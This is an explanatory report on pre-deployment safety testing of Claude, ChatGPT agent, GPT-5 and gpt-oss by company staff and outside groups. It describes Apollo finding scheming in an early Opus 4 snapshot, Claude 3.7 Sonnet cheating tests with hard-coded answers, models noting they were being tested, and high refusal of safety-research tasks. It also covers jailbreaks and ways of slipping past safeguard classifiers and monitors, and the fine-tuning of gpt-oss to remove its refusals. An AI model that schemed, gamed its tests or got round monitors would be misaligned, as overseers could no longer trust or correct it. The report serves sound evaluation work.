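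*Notes on Claude 4 system card*, a commentary on the discussion site LessWrong, raises the question: "So the external auditors tell you 'do not deploy'. What do you do?" Anthropic said its own staff had made largely the same observations about that snapshot. It attributed most of the scheming to the harmful-instructions problem, which it had not yet fixed when Apollo ran its tests. Most of Apollo's scenarios used a system prompt that told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", so a model that followed system prompts too readily would do badly. Anthropic also thought that artificial details, such as a company called "SocialMedia Co.", made the absolute level of risk uncertain, but it still found the increase over Claude 3.7 Sonnet highly concerning.

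Anthropic then fixed the obedience problem and released a different version of the model, for which it had no test results from Apollo. Its staff had examined similar scenarios with their own tools, and Anthropic believed from this that the final model behaved roughly like others already in use. A contributor to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, called it "a strange choice" to get such advice and then not bring Apollo back for the final evaluations. They thought it far worse that other companies neither admitted such risks nor took reasonable precautions.

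The objection seems right. Anthropic's explanation is plausible, but it could have been checked by running the same tests on the final model. The tools staff used instead had a small flaw. Anthropic had trained the model on a few prompts from its automated auditing agents to correct some of the early problems, then used the same agents to measure the improvement. It expected this overlap to have little effect on the results and added new instructions as a precaution. Apollo's tests would have avoided the overlap.

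Anthropic did not give Apollo a second look at Opus 4, though doing so would also have been practical. For the same release, Eleos AI Research, an outside group that studies whether AI systems could have welfare, interviewed an intermediate snapshot and later checked its findings on the final model.

Apollo's case fits poorly with the hiring argument. Apollo, an outside organisation under contract, had an early snapshot and found what the staff had found, while there was still time for a slow repair. It did not have access to the late version, which is usually said to be the only one outsiders get. However, Apollo was looking for deception, and a biology group might not have received the same snapshot.

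### Specialists and the fine-tuning team

In the Opus 4 card, Anthropic says that its "internal subject matter experts promptly shared findings with the finetuning team", and that this improved later versions of the models. This is almost exactly what the timing argument predicts. In the card's child safety example, an early version of Opus 4 sometimes gave too much detail in response to requests about children before establishing what the user wanted. Staff worked with the fine-tuning team, and later snapshots did better.

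Anthropic reports a similar case with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An early snapshot was more willing than previous models to answer ambiguous questions about children. In-house experts did not think this greatly increased the risk of real harm, but the answers fell short of the company's standards. The experts passed the results to the fine-tuning team, which produced new snapshots to correct the problem. By launch, both models performed about as well on child safety as their predecessors.

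In this case, staff specialists found a specific weakness in an early snapshot, and Anthropic changed the training in response. Deciding whether an ambiguous question about a child deserves a detailed answer also takes more judgement than spotting a terrorist plot. Anthropic does not say how long the repairs took, so the same finding might have led to the same repair even if it had come a few weeks later.

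Neither card describes a case in which a biologist or cybersecurity specialist found something in an intermediate snapshot that led Anthropic to change the model's training.

For biology, the gap may exist because the tests mostly measured what the model could do, often with its refusals removed. The natural response to a high score is to strengthen the safeguards, which Anthropic did. Anthropic also keeps some of its CBRN thresholds and results secret, so there may be examples it has chosen not to publish. In cybersecurity, Anthropic had less to act on. Opus 4 was the first Claude model to complete one of the company's network-attack challenges without help, but Anthropic saw no catastrophic risk, and its policy set no formal threshold for cyber abilities.

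Some useful discoveries did not require a subject specialist. While training Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic found that the model sometimes cheated on programming tasks by writing code that simply returned the expected test answers. People who tried the model had missed this because it was rare in normal use. Automated classifiers caught it in the training transcripts, and staff partly corrected it before launch. Anthropic also asked employees to spend at least an hour each exploring near-final versions of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. The employees filed over 100 formal reports, none of which raised a major new concern about the models' alignment.

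### Later Claude models

Anthropic seems to have continued testing snapshots during training. Its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* and 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 both have the general structure of the Opus 4 card. The Sonnet 4.6 card also keeps the "Iterative model evaluations" section, which Anthropic used in the Opus 4 card to describe its snapshot tests.

Claude Sonnet 5, also released in 2026, still has some of the weakness that staff worked hardest to remove from Opus 4. Anthropic reports that it resists misuse better overall than Sonnet 4.6 but is slightly more susceptible to harmful system prompts and prefill attacks.

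## ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 and Claude's classifiers: government testers before release

In May 2025, UK AISI began trying to break OpenAI's protections against biological misuse. It continued through the release of ChatGPT agent on 17 July and GPT-5 on 7 August. OpenAI fixed the flaws the testers found, and the testers then attacked the improved version. Anthropic had a similar arrangement with both UK AISI and US CAISI. These testers worked for governments, but they took part in the same cycle of finding and fixing flaws that, according to the timing argument, only employees can. But they worked mostly on the protections around the models, and much less on models still in training.

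### The protections on ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent can browse the web, run code and carry out multi-step tasks. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company treated it as having High capability in biology and chemistry as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It was the first OpenAI release treated this way, so the company needed its stronger safeguards working by launch.

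OpenAI trained the model to withhold dangerous biological help and added further checks. A fast classifier checked whether a conversation was about biology. If it was, a second model, the monitor, assigned the material to one of OpenAI's categories of biological threat and determined whether it was safe to show the user. These checks covered the user's messages, the agent's use of outside tools and its final answers. OpenAI also used software and human reviewers to find and ban people who kept asking for dangerous material.

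Each layer sometimes failed. When experienced red teamers with relevant doctorates tried to defeat the model's training, the release candidate still answered safely 88% of the time. The classifier caught 96% of biology-related material, and the monitor caught 84% of the dangerous content in a deliberately difficult test set.

UK AISI was looking for universal jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards that work across a wide range of harmful requests. OpenAI concentrated on these because it expected an attacker would need a model's help for weeks or months to cause severe harm.

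### What OpenAI gave UK AISI

An ordinary attacker sees only the product's answers and refusals. UK AISI had much more to work with, as the company explains in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). OpenAI provided:

- prototypes of safeguards that were not yet public
- helpful-only models
- its internal policy on biological misuse
- the monitor's chain of thought, which is the reasoning the monitor writes out before giving a verdict
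- versions of the system with some protections switched off, so that testers could attack one part at a time
- custom configurations that OpenAI built in response to earlier results

The monitor's reasoning was especially useful because testers could see why an attempt had failed. OpenAI also stopped its enforcement system from banning the testers' accounts. The two teams met about once a week, and the testers worked directly with OpenAI's technical staff on specific problems.

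For testing safeguards, the government testers had nearly all the access an employee could have wanted. This access made the test less realistic, and OpenAI points out that some of the failures would have been much harder for malicious users to discover. But the purpose was to find weaknesses quickly, and the extra information helped with that.

### Four rounds of attack and repair

UK AISI started testing before it had ChatGPT agent. Its first tests used o3, which OpenAI had released in April, with an earlier version of the safeguards. Over four rounds of testing and patching, UK AISI found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI reports that it patched all seven.

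OpenAI does not say on which day in May the work began, so UK AISI had between 47 and 77 days before ChatGPT agent came out. There were four rounds in that time, so each round of testing and repair took at most about 19 days on average. The invented example in the first section allowed 5 days for a round with a classifier fix. The real rounds may have been slower, but each could include several repairs.

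By the time GPT-5 came out, UK AISI had submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI's repairs were of three kinds:

- **Product fixes.** OpenAI corrected configuration errors that let harmful material in or out without a check.
- **Enforcement fixes.** It corrected the way its systems carried out its policies.
- **Classifier training.** It gave its classifiers further training on particular weaknesses. It also used UK AISI's universal jailbreaks to improve its monitoring and measure the result.

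None of these repairs required OpenAI to retrain the main model. The configuration errors also weaken the idea that earlier testing is always better, because they were faults in the assembled product that someone testing a bare checkpoint months before would not have found. OpenAI says testing the product end to end was especially beneficial.

According to OpenAI, UK AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger by the end of this period. Finding a universal attack now took sophisticated techniques and set off so many automated warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack was ready.

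Even so, OpenAI released GPT-5 while still patching a jailbreak that UK AISI had found. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), UK AISI found several ways past the model's own refusals. The monitor flagged the resulting answers in most cases, but this jailbreak got past every layer. OpenAI again argued that anyone developing the attack would have set off many warnings and eventually lost their account.

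UK AISI had been testing for at least 68 days by then, so a lack of time doesn't explain why the repair was unfinished. Testers can keep finding new attacks for as long as they look, and some will always turn up near the launch, whether the testers are employees or outsiders.

### Outsiders with less time

Other outside groups, including the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, tested the biological safeguards for much shorter periods. OpenAI also contracted 19 people with doctorates in biology to attack GPT-5 through the API, the connection that software developers use.

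| Testers | Product | Time | Main findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | ChatGPT agent | May to mid-July | Seven universal attacks |
| FAR.AI | ChatGPT agent | 40 hours over two weeks | Three weaknesses that defeated some layers |
| UK AISI | GPT-5 | May to early August | Several jailbreaks of the model's refusals, one of which passed every layer |
| FAR.AI | GPT-5 | 80 hours over one week | Several partial weaknesses and a possible way past the monitoring, with much poorer answers |
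| Biology PhDs | GPT-5 | About 380 hours over ten days | 46 reports, three with practically useful information that the monitor would have blocked |

UK AISI got furthest, but it also had better information, so the comparison can't separate the effect of time from the effect of access.

Short projects also led to repairs. Sixteen red teamers with biosafety-related doctorates made 179 submissions about ChatGPT agent, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's thresholds for biological risk. Before release, OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. For GPT-5, two outside groups spent two weeks looking for prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material a model reads, such as a web page. They reported 47 findings, ten of which OpenAI considered notable. OpenAI made some of the repairs before release and left others for later.

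A short test can also go wrong for reasons outside the tester's control. While SecureBio was testing ChatGPT agent, the product seemed to start answering after one short burst of reasoning, without its usual long series of searches and calculations. Its scores on some of SecureBio's tests fell below those of o3. Someone with months of access could repeat the tests once the product was working normally.

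### A fix within one business day

US CAISI also tested OpenAI's biological safeguards, but its best-documented findings are about the security of ChatGPT agent. CAISI found two vulnerabilities that, under certain circumstances, could have let an attacker take over the computer systems available to the agent during a session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in. The victim of such an attack would have been the user, whereas the biological tests were about users who might harm others.

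CAISI used its early access to ChatGPT agent to learn how the system worked, but found the vulnerabilities later, while testing the released product. The team first thought they were useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections, but after further analysis it found a way past them and built an attack that worked about half the time. CAISI reported this to OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day.

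Early access helped CAISI understand the product, but it did not lead to this repair before launch. The late discovery was still useful because the repair was quick. Users were exposed in the meantime, probably for no more than a couple of weeks, since OpenAI dates the collaboration to July.

CAISI also needed time to recognise what it had found. If its access had ended after the first analysis, it might have reported the two bugs as harmless. OpenAI gives much of the credit to the team's mix of skills, since the attack used both conventional cybersecurity and machine learning.

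### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic designed its Constitutional Classifiers to stop jailbreaks, particularly those that seek help with CBRN weapons. It trains them on examples generated from a "constitution", a written set of rules about permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, calls them a promising defence but says no defence is perfectly robust.

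Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes an arrangement much like OpenAI's. UK AISI and US CAISI each tested several versions of Claude's classifiers before deployment, on models including Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released with ASL-3 safeguards, and Claude Opus 4.1. The testers received prototypes of the safeguards and models with every level of protection, from none to the full set. They also had design documents, lists of known vulnerabilities and the detailed content policy.

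Anthropic also let the government testers see the classifiers' scores. Each score rated how suspicious an attempt was, so the testers could tell whether a change had brought them closer to getting past the classifiers. At critical times, the teams were in contact every day.

The institutes found weaknesses before and after deployment. Some attacks used hidden instructions to mislead the classifiers, while others disguised harmful text so the classifiers did not recognise it. The testers also built software that automatically improved weak attacks. Anthropic generally responded by patching the weakness or improving its detection.

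In response to one universal jailbreak, Anthropic decided that a patch would not be enough and restructured its safeguard architecture to address the underlying type of vulnerability. This is the clearest case in either company's account of outsiders changing a safeguard's basic design. Anthropic does not say how long the work took or whether it finished before a particular release, but restructuring presumably takes longer than patching.

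Anthropic has since redesigned the classifiers so that one classifier reads each answer in the context of the question. The original system checked questions and answers separately. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that this was a weakness because an answer can look harmless on its own. Anthropic's 2025 account gives no details of the earlier restructuring, so the two changes may be unrelated.

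### Safeguards and checkpoints

Nearly all the fixes the two companies describe were to protections around the model, which engineers can often repair in days, even close to a launch.

Developers can also build and test these protections before the model they will protect is ready. Attacks that UK AISI developed in its work on o3 still worked on ChatGPT agent. OpenAI then used ChatGPT agent's monitoring models for GPT-5 and did not repeat its own tests of them. A tester who had worked on that monitoring therefore already knew much of GPT-5's protection. For this kind of work, early access to the safeguards can be more useful than early access to the next model.

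The same reasoning does not extend to a problem in the model's training, such as the harmful-instructions failure in Claude Opus 4. In these projects, neither UK AISI nor US CAISI ran a comparable test of what outsiders can achieve during training.

Some outsiders tested checkpoints in 2025. Microsoft's AI Red Team spent several weeks testing multiple checkpoints of GPT-5's reasoning model, using more than 70 Microsoft experts and nearly a million automated conversations. The tests covered malware and help with CBRN weapons, among other subjects. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, so the review was not independent, but the experts were not OpenAI employees. In another project, biology red teamers compared GPT-5 with o3 and did a small part of their testing on earlier checkpoints.

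OpenAI does not link either project to a particular change in GPT-5's training. METR, which assessed other risks, noted that it got access after the best time to act on them.

### Continuity without employment

Both companies concluded that long collaborations were better than single tests. OpenAI writes that these collaborations can "go deeper and yield more value than one-off pre-deployment evaluations". Anthropic says that sustained work lets outside teams develop deep expertise in a system and find more complex vulnerabilities.

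Neither company measured this, and both were publicising partnerships they wanted to continue, but the details support their claims. OpenAI built new test configurations from UK AISI's earlier results, and CAISI used what it had learned from early access when it attacked the finished product. The government testers built up this knowledge through an agreement that covered more than one release, much as employees do by staying in their jobs. Some of the advantage people attribute to employment may therefore come from working with the same company over time.

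A long-standing agreement also reduces the wait for contracts. According to ANSI's *US AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024), CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with both companies in 2024 that gave it access to major models before and after release. OpenAI gave CAISI early access to GPT-5 under a newly signed, updated agreement, so there was still some paperwork, but OpenAI mentions no delay. Both companies' agreements were still in force in May 2026 after another renegotiation, and CAISI had added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

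OpenAI still needed capable staff to build the special access, assess UK AISI's reports and make the repairs. Biology experts also labelled the difficult examples that OpenAI used to test its monitor.

Anthropic says it shared its safeguard designs and known vulnerabilities with "trusted government red-teamers". Private testers who also work for competitors may find it harder to get the same access.

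### What the institutes have published

Most of the detail about these collaborations comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which chose what to disclose. The institutes published very little about the work. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies provided in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of their safeguards, but it gives no findings and refers readers to the companies' posts. The American statement, NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), also refers readers to the companies, though it attributes "concrete security improvements" to CAISI's work. The institutes evidently accepted the companies' accounts, but neither added evidence an outsider could check.

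In *Our 2025 year in review* (2025), UK AISI's director, Adam Beaumont, wrote that biosecurity testing with OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed "dozens of vulnerabilities", including new routes to universal jailbreaks. That fits with OpenAI's count of more than a dozen reports from its part of the work.

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart and finds that the second took expert red teamers 40 times as long to jailbreak for biological misuse. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, gave the times as 10 minutes and 7 hours in a 2025 talk, *State of Jailbreaks*. UK AISI still found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

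This is better evidence of improvement than the companies' own assurances, but it does not show that the collaborations caused the improvement. UK AISI does not name the two models, and a comparison of two models is weak evidence about the rest. The institute says differences in robustness usually depend on how much effort and how many resources a company has put into "building, testing, and deploying strong defences", according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. That effort could include outside testing as well as the work of the company's staff. Davies's figures also suggest that companies concentrated on biology, since jailbreaks took about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

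UK AISI was still testing OpenAI's safeguards in 2026, by then against malicious hacking. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the red team broke through the protections on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. The jailbreak of the model, GPT-5.5, worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied for the test, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI patched the safeguards, but Digital Today, a South Korean news site, reports that a configuration problem prevented the final check of whether they worked.

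## gpt-oss and the nuclear classifier: when early access was not what was scarce

A developer can patch its protections after launch only if it runs the model itself. On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and train further. OpenAI cannot take back a downloaded copy, ban the person using it or add a safeguard to it, even if a tester finds a serious danger a week after the release.

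Testing before release therefore mattered even more for gpt-oss than for the earlier models. But the advantage OpenAI's staff had over outsiders came from computing power and engineering rather than earlier access. Later that month, Anthropic announced a classifier for nuclear weapons questions, for which the scarce resource was knowledge that the US government keeps secret.

### Training gpt-oss to do its worst

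Refusals give little protection in an open-weight model, because an attacker can train them away. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI's staff did this themselves and measured how dangerous the result was. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls the method malicious fine-tuning. The paper assumes an attacker who has strong technical skills, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but who could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

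The staff used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training strengthens the behaviour that earns rewards. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities.

They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist data, some of which OpenAI had created with Gryphon Scientific. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system or decodes a file to find hidden text. They used the system OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models. They did not release the modified versions.

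All this work started from a near-final checkpoint of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b. Staff may have had earlier checkpoints, but an attacker would download the finished model, so a late checkpoint was more informative.

### Below o3, and close to other open models

OpenAI mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, which it had already judged to be below its High threshold. After fine-tuning, gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on a test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists rarely write down, but did worse on OpenAI's other biology tests.

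The cyber training achieved little. On professional-level challenges, the fine-tuned model scored three percentage points below o3. The original gpt-oss had never refused the cyber tasks, so removing refusals could not help. Many of its failures, such as misjudging time limits or abandoning promising approaches too soon, had nothing to do with security knowledge. No model could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints.

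SecureBio tested the fine-tuned model on biology too. On average, the model performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, a leading open-weight model. Two newer open models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out after SecureBio had finished, so OpenAI's staff ran the extra comparisons and found both competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. Having staff on hand helped when the new models came out, but SecureBio could have tested them without special access, since their weights were public.

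OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High capability in either field, even after fine-tuning.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in comparing gpt-oss with other open models. Each new release may add only a little danger, while a series of them gradually reaches a dangerous level. The tests may also have missed some of what gpt-oss could do, because the training sets were fairly small and the tools around the model were simple. But OpenAI did not fine-tune the competing models, so it probably underestimated how dangerous they could become and made gpt-oss look worse by comparison.

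One result concerned the pretraining data, so it could help only a later model. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of that data and cut several other biology datasets by about half. When staff compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained without those cuts, they found no substantial effect on biology scores.

### Reviewing the method without the model

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, who has studied how AI agents exploit software flaws, to criticise how its staff had done the fine-tuning. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) calls this a methodology review. OpenAI did not ask outsiders to repeat the fine-tuning.

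In such a review, outsiders examine whether a test measures the ability that would lead to harm. A high score on questions about pathogens, for example, might reflect knowledge of ordinary microbiology and be weak evidence of the ability to make a weapon. Reviewers also look for missing tasks or types of user, and check whether the scoring and statistics support the conclusion. They do not rerun the tests, so they cannot catch mistakes in how the developer ran them.

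The gpt-oss reviewers received a draft of the paper, unpublished details of the training data and results from an earlier trial of the method on o4-mini. They also had a one-hour question-and-answer session with the paper's authors. METR (2025) does not list gpt-oss access among the materials it received. METR could still find weaknesses in the method because OpenAI had already tried it on o4-mini.

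The process took several weeks. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that were relevant to catastrophic risk, would improve the tests or the attempts to draw out dangerous abilities, and could be carried out within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

The 14-day rule excluded slower improvements, which gives the timing argument some support. But OpenAI could have allowed time for them by showing reviewers the o4-mini work sooner, without giving anyone an earlier checkpoint of gpt-oss.

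OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the overall number of recommendations, and METR gives its own breakdown.

| Recommendations | Whose count | Made | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reviewers | OpenAI | 22 | 11 |
| All reviewers, high urgency | OpenAI | 12 | 9 |
| METR | OpenAI, as reported by METR | 17 | 9 |
| METR | METR | 17 | 8 |
| METR, high urgency | METR | 6 | 5, plus 1 in part |

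OpenAI adopted about half of the recommendations and most of the urgent ones, but it rejected three that reviewers had marked as urgent. One was to let the model make several attempts and pick the best in every evaluation, which OpenAI expected to add little. Another was to compare refusals with those of closed models. The third was to drop a test called ProtocolQA from the criteria for High capability. OpenAI replied that dropping it would leave a major gap and that broader changes to the criteria were out of scope for the release.

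### The protocol-debugging test

The reviewers' most important contribution also concerned ProtocolQA. It tests whether a model can fix a mistake in a protocol (a step-by-step laboratory procedure), given a description of the procedure and the failed result.

METR noticed that a low score on ProtocolQA could keep a model out of the High category, because OpenAI's o3 had beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology evaluations but not on this one. A low score might also mean that OpenAI had not trained the model on that kind of task. An attacker who did that training would then get a more dangerous model than the one OpenAI had tested.

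METR recommended checking ProtocolQA further and fine-tuning on data that resembled it more closely. OpenAI had o3 insert errors into existing protocols and added the altered versions as training examples. It also fixed problems that had made an earlier version of ProtocolQA overestimate performance, and reran every model.

OpenAI also built a new test, TroubleshootingBench, from 52 procedures that scientists had used in their own laboratories. The procedures were not available online, so a model could not do well by having seen the answers during training.

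Every model, even the fine-tuned one, scored below the median expert's 42% on ProtocolQA. On TroubleshootingBench, they all scored below 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score among OpenAI's experts.

The reviewers had changed the training and the tests but not the verdict. Their work was still valuable because a low score is much better evidence when it comes after targeted training. None of the published changes altered the weights released to the public.

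METR may not deserve all the credit for the new training data. It lists the data as a response to its recommendation, but Wallace and colleagues write that their own early experiments had shown the model was weakest, compared with experts, at protocol debugging. Both accounts may be true, and OpenAI does say that the assessors' feedback changed the final fine-tuning process.

METR had less success when it asked for clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI first answered that it makes a holistic judgement. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them. METR also had to remove a reference in its own account to differences between the draft and published papers, because OpenAI considers its drafts confidential. Some employees presumably knew the thresholds, but OpenAI could have told the reviewers too, since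 they had already signed a nondisclosure agreement.

### What OpenAI's staff had that reviewers lacked

OpenAI says it chose a review over independent testing because few organizations outside major AI companies have the infrastructure and technical expertise for large worst-case experiments. This is a good reason to have in-house capacity, since someone must run the training, notice when it goes wrong and know the system well enough to get the most out of the model. An outside team without a computing cluster could not have done that, however early it received the checkpoint.

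The gpt-oss study supports employing machine-learning engineers more than it supports employing biologists. Wallace and colleagues say that data on dangerous capabilities needs careful curation by specialists, and that assembling some of their datasets probably took more expertise than a novice would have. But specialists can do that work as contractors, and Gryphon Scientific, an outside firm, had already supplied some of it.

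OpenAI's explanation also fits a little awkwardly with its imagined attacker, who has strong infrastructure and millions of dollars. Such attackers must be rare if almost nobody outside the major companies has those resources, and if attackers can get them, a well-funded evaluator could too. The study probably assumed an unusually capable attacker on purpose, while independent evaluators have to work with ordinary budgets.

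A developer could reduce the shortage by letting outsiders fine-tune models on its computers. ARC lacked that kind of access when it tested GPT-4. Outsiders would need time to learn the training system, and the developer would have to trust them with it, but they would not have to become employees.

### A classifier built around two sets of secrets

Nuclear weapons pose a different problem because much of the relevant knowledge is classified. Under the "born secret" doctrine, which comes from the US Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapons can be classified from the moment someone creates it, even outside government. Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* discusses how the doctrine might apply to AI models and their outputs.

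A developer could hire a former weapons scientist, but secrecy rules would still bar that person from explaining classified details to colleagues who lack clearance or writing them into a classifier's training data. Even if the company employed people with current clearances, as defence contractors do, the government would decide what they could see and what they could share with the engineers.

Anthropic built its classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the US nuclear stockpile, and with Department of Energy laboratories. It was designed to separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy.

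Each side had information it could not give the other. The NNSA had to protect classified knowledge, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic describes how they worked around this:

1. NNSA staff spent a year red teaming Claude in a secure environment.
2. Drawing on that experience, the agency wrote a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons development. It kept the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it.
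3. Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams used the list to build a classifier.
4. Anthropic generated artificial prompts, some worrying and some harmless, based on examples from the NNSA. It ran them through the classifier and sent the agency the results.
5. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic made improvements, and the two sides repeated the cycle.

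The agency could therefore correct the classifier's mistakes without revealing the classified reasons for its judgements, and Anthropic did not have to share any real conversations. This feedback loop was much like those between developers and government testers in the previous section, except that the outsiders also defined what was dangerous.

### Behind the 96% accuracy

The test set contained more than 300 artificial prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, it labeled 96.2% of the prompts correctly.

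These figures also reveal the rough make-up of the test. Since every error was a missed harmful prompt, the share of harmful prompts multiplied by 5.2% must equal the overall error rate of 3.8%:

share of harmful prompts = 3.8 ÷ 5.2 ≈ 73%

In a set of 300, that would mean about 220 harmful prompts, of which the classifier missed 11 or 12, and only about 80 harmless ones. But in real traffic, almost all conversations about nuclear subjects are innocent.

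Eighty harmless prompts are too few to rule out a troublesome rate of false alarms. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of harmless conversations, it would still have about a 45% chance of flagging none of 80 (0.99^80). Suppose, as an invented example, that with this error rate it monitored a million harmless nuclear conversations and 100 harmful ones. It would catch about 95 of the harmful conversations, but reviewers would have to find them among 10,000 false alarms.

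The classifier did raise some false alarms once Anthropic began using it. When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, it flagged conversations that were only about the news. Another Anthropic tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, then correctly identified them as harmless. Anthropic does not publish the false-alarm rate in real use.

Anthropic also had a small blind test. Some of its red teamers, who did not know the classifier was running, sent Claude deliberately worrying prompts, and the classifier flagged them. Anthropic does not say how many prompts there were, and someone trying to hide their purpose would be harder to catch.

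The classifier was still an experimental addition to Anthropic's safeguards and monitored only part of Claude's traffic. Anthropic describes it as a way to identify misuse, whereas its Constitutional Classifiers are meant to stop jailbreaks.

### Sixteen months with public models

The red teaming began in April 2024 with Claude 3 Sonnet. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the pilot would run until February 2025 so that the NNSA could also test Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had unveiled in June. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that the classifier was already running on some of Claude's traffic when Anthropic announced it on 21 August 2025.

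The project therefore took at most about 16 months from the first red teaming to deployment. The NNSA spent roughly the first 12 months learning how Claude handled nuclear subjects. The NNSA and Anthropic then built, tested and deployed the classifier in at most about four months. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 during the project.

There may also have been a delay before testing started. In its system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic dates the formal partnership to February 2024, two months before red teaming began. Paperwork may explain little of that gap, because Anthropic had to prepare Claude for a top secret environment, which it did through Amazon Web Services. But in a later announcement, Anthropic dates the partnership to April, so there may have been no gap.

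Early checkpoints would have made little difference to this work. The NNSA's list describes signs of a dangerous conversation, which do not depend on the version of Claude. The agency could learn what it needed from already public models, and Anthropic could apply the result to later ones.

Neither Anthropic nor the NNSA could have built the nuclear classifier alone. The NNSA had access to the classified knowledge because of its position as a government agency. Anthropic's employees wrote the classifier, connected it to Claude's traffic and examined the false alarms, which they could do because their jobs gave them access to the company's systems and user conversations.

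Because the partnership moved slowly, this protection would have come more than a year late if Claude had already been able to give serious help with nuclear weapons in 2024. Anthropic has not published the NNSA's findings, so the public cannot tell how much risk the company was taking. A developer that expects to need classified expertise should begin the partnership well before it has a dangerous model, even if it hires more staff.

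The nuclear case does not fully apply to biology, because biologists can use a large unclassified literature and developers can hire people who know it. Anthropic planned to share its nuclear approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum so that they could build similar protections with the NNSA.

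## Claude Opus 4.6: outside testers with days to work

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. Before the release, UK AISI spent three working days testing it for misalignment, or behaviour its developers did not intend. US CAISI had one week each to test it on biology and cybersecurity. Apollo Research gave no formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop. Anthropic's own staff had tested versions of the model throughout its training.

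No other release better supports the claim that outside testers get too little time. But UK AISI, which had the shortest window at three days, was not testing for misuse.

### What the outsiders could do

Anthropic gave UK AISI an early snapshot and let it choose which misalignment risks to test. UK AISI tested whether the model would sabotage AI safety research if a developer used it internally, and found no sabotage. The model refused 26% of safety research tasks, compared with 62% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 60% for Claude Opus 4.5. UK AISI later confirmed that its conclusions seemed to hold for the final model, though it had tried only a limited number of scenarios.

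UK AISI spent three days on this testing, but it may have had the snapshot for longer. The two government institutes also assessed CBRN and cyber capabilities and the ASL-3 safeguards, and Anthropic does not say how long UK AISI spent on any of these. A biologist at the institute may therefore have had more than three days.

CAISI's two windows did concern misuse. In biology, it worked with other parts of the US government to see whether the model could give experts accurate protocols and workable ideas in a national security context. Anthropic does not publish the results. In cybersecurity, CAISI ran the model on hundreds of challenges and had it help specialists with real tasks. This work uncovered several previously unknown vulnerabilities in other organisations' software, which CAISI planned to report to its maintainers. CAISI evidently learned something important about the model's abilities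 within a week.

Apollo received an early checkpoint on 24 January, 12 days before the release, and another on 26 January. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that its testing window was shorter than that. Apollo saw no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model's output often included remarks that it was being tested. A model may behave better when it detects a test, so Apollo did not think it could learn much without substantial further experiments. It asked readers not to treat its work as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

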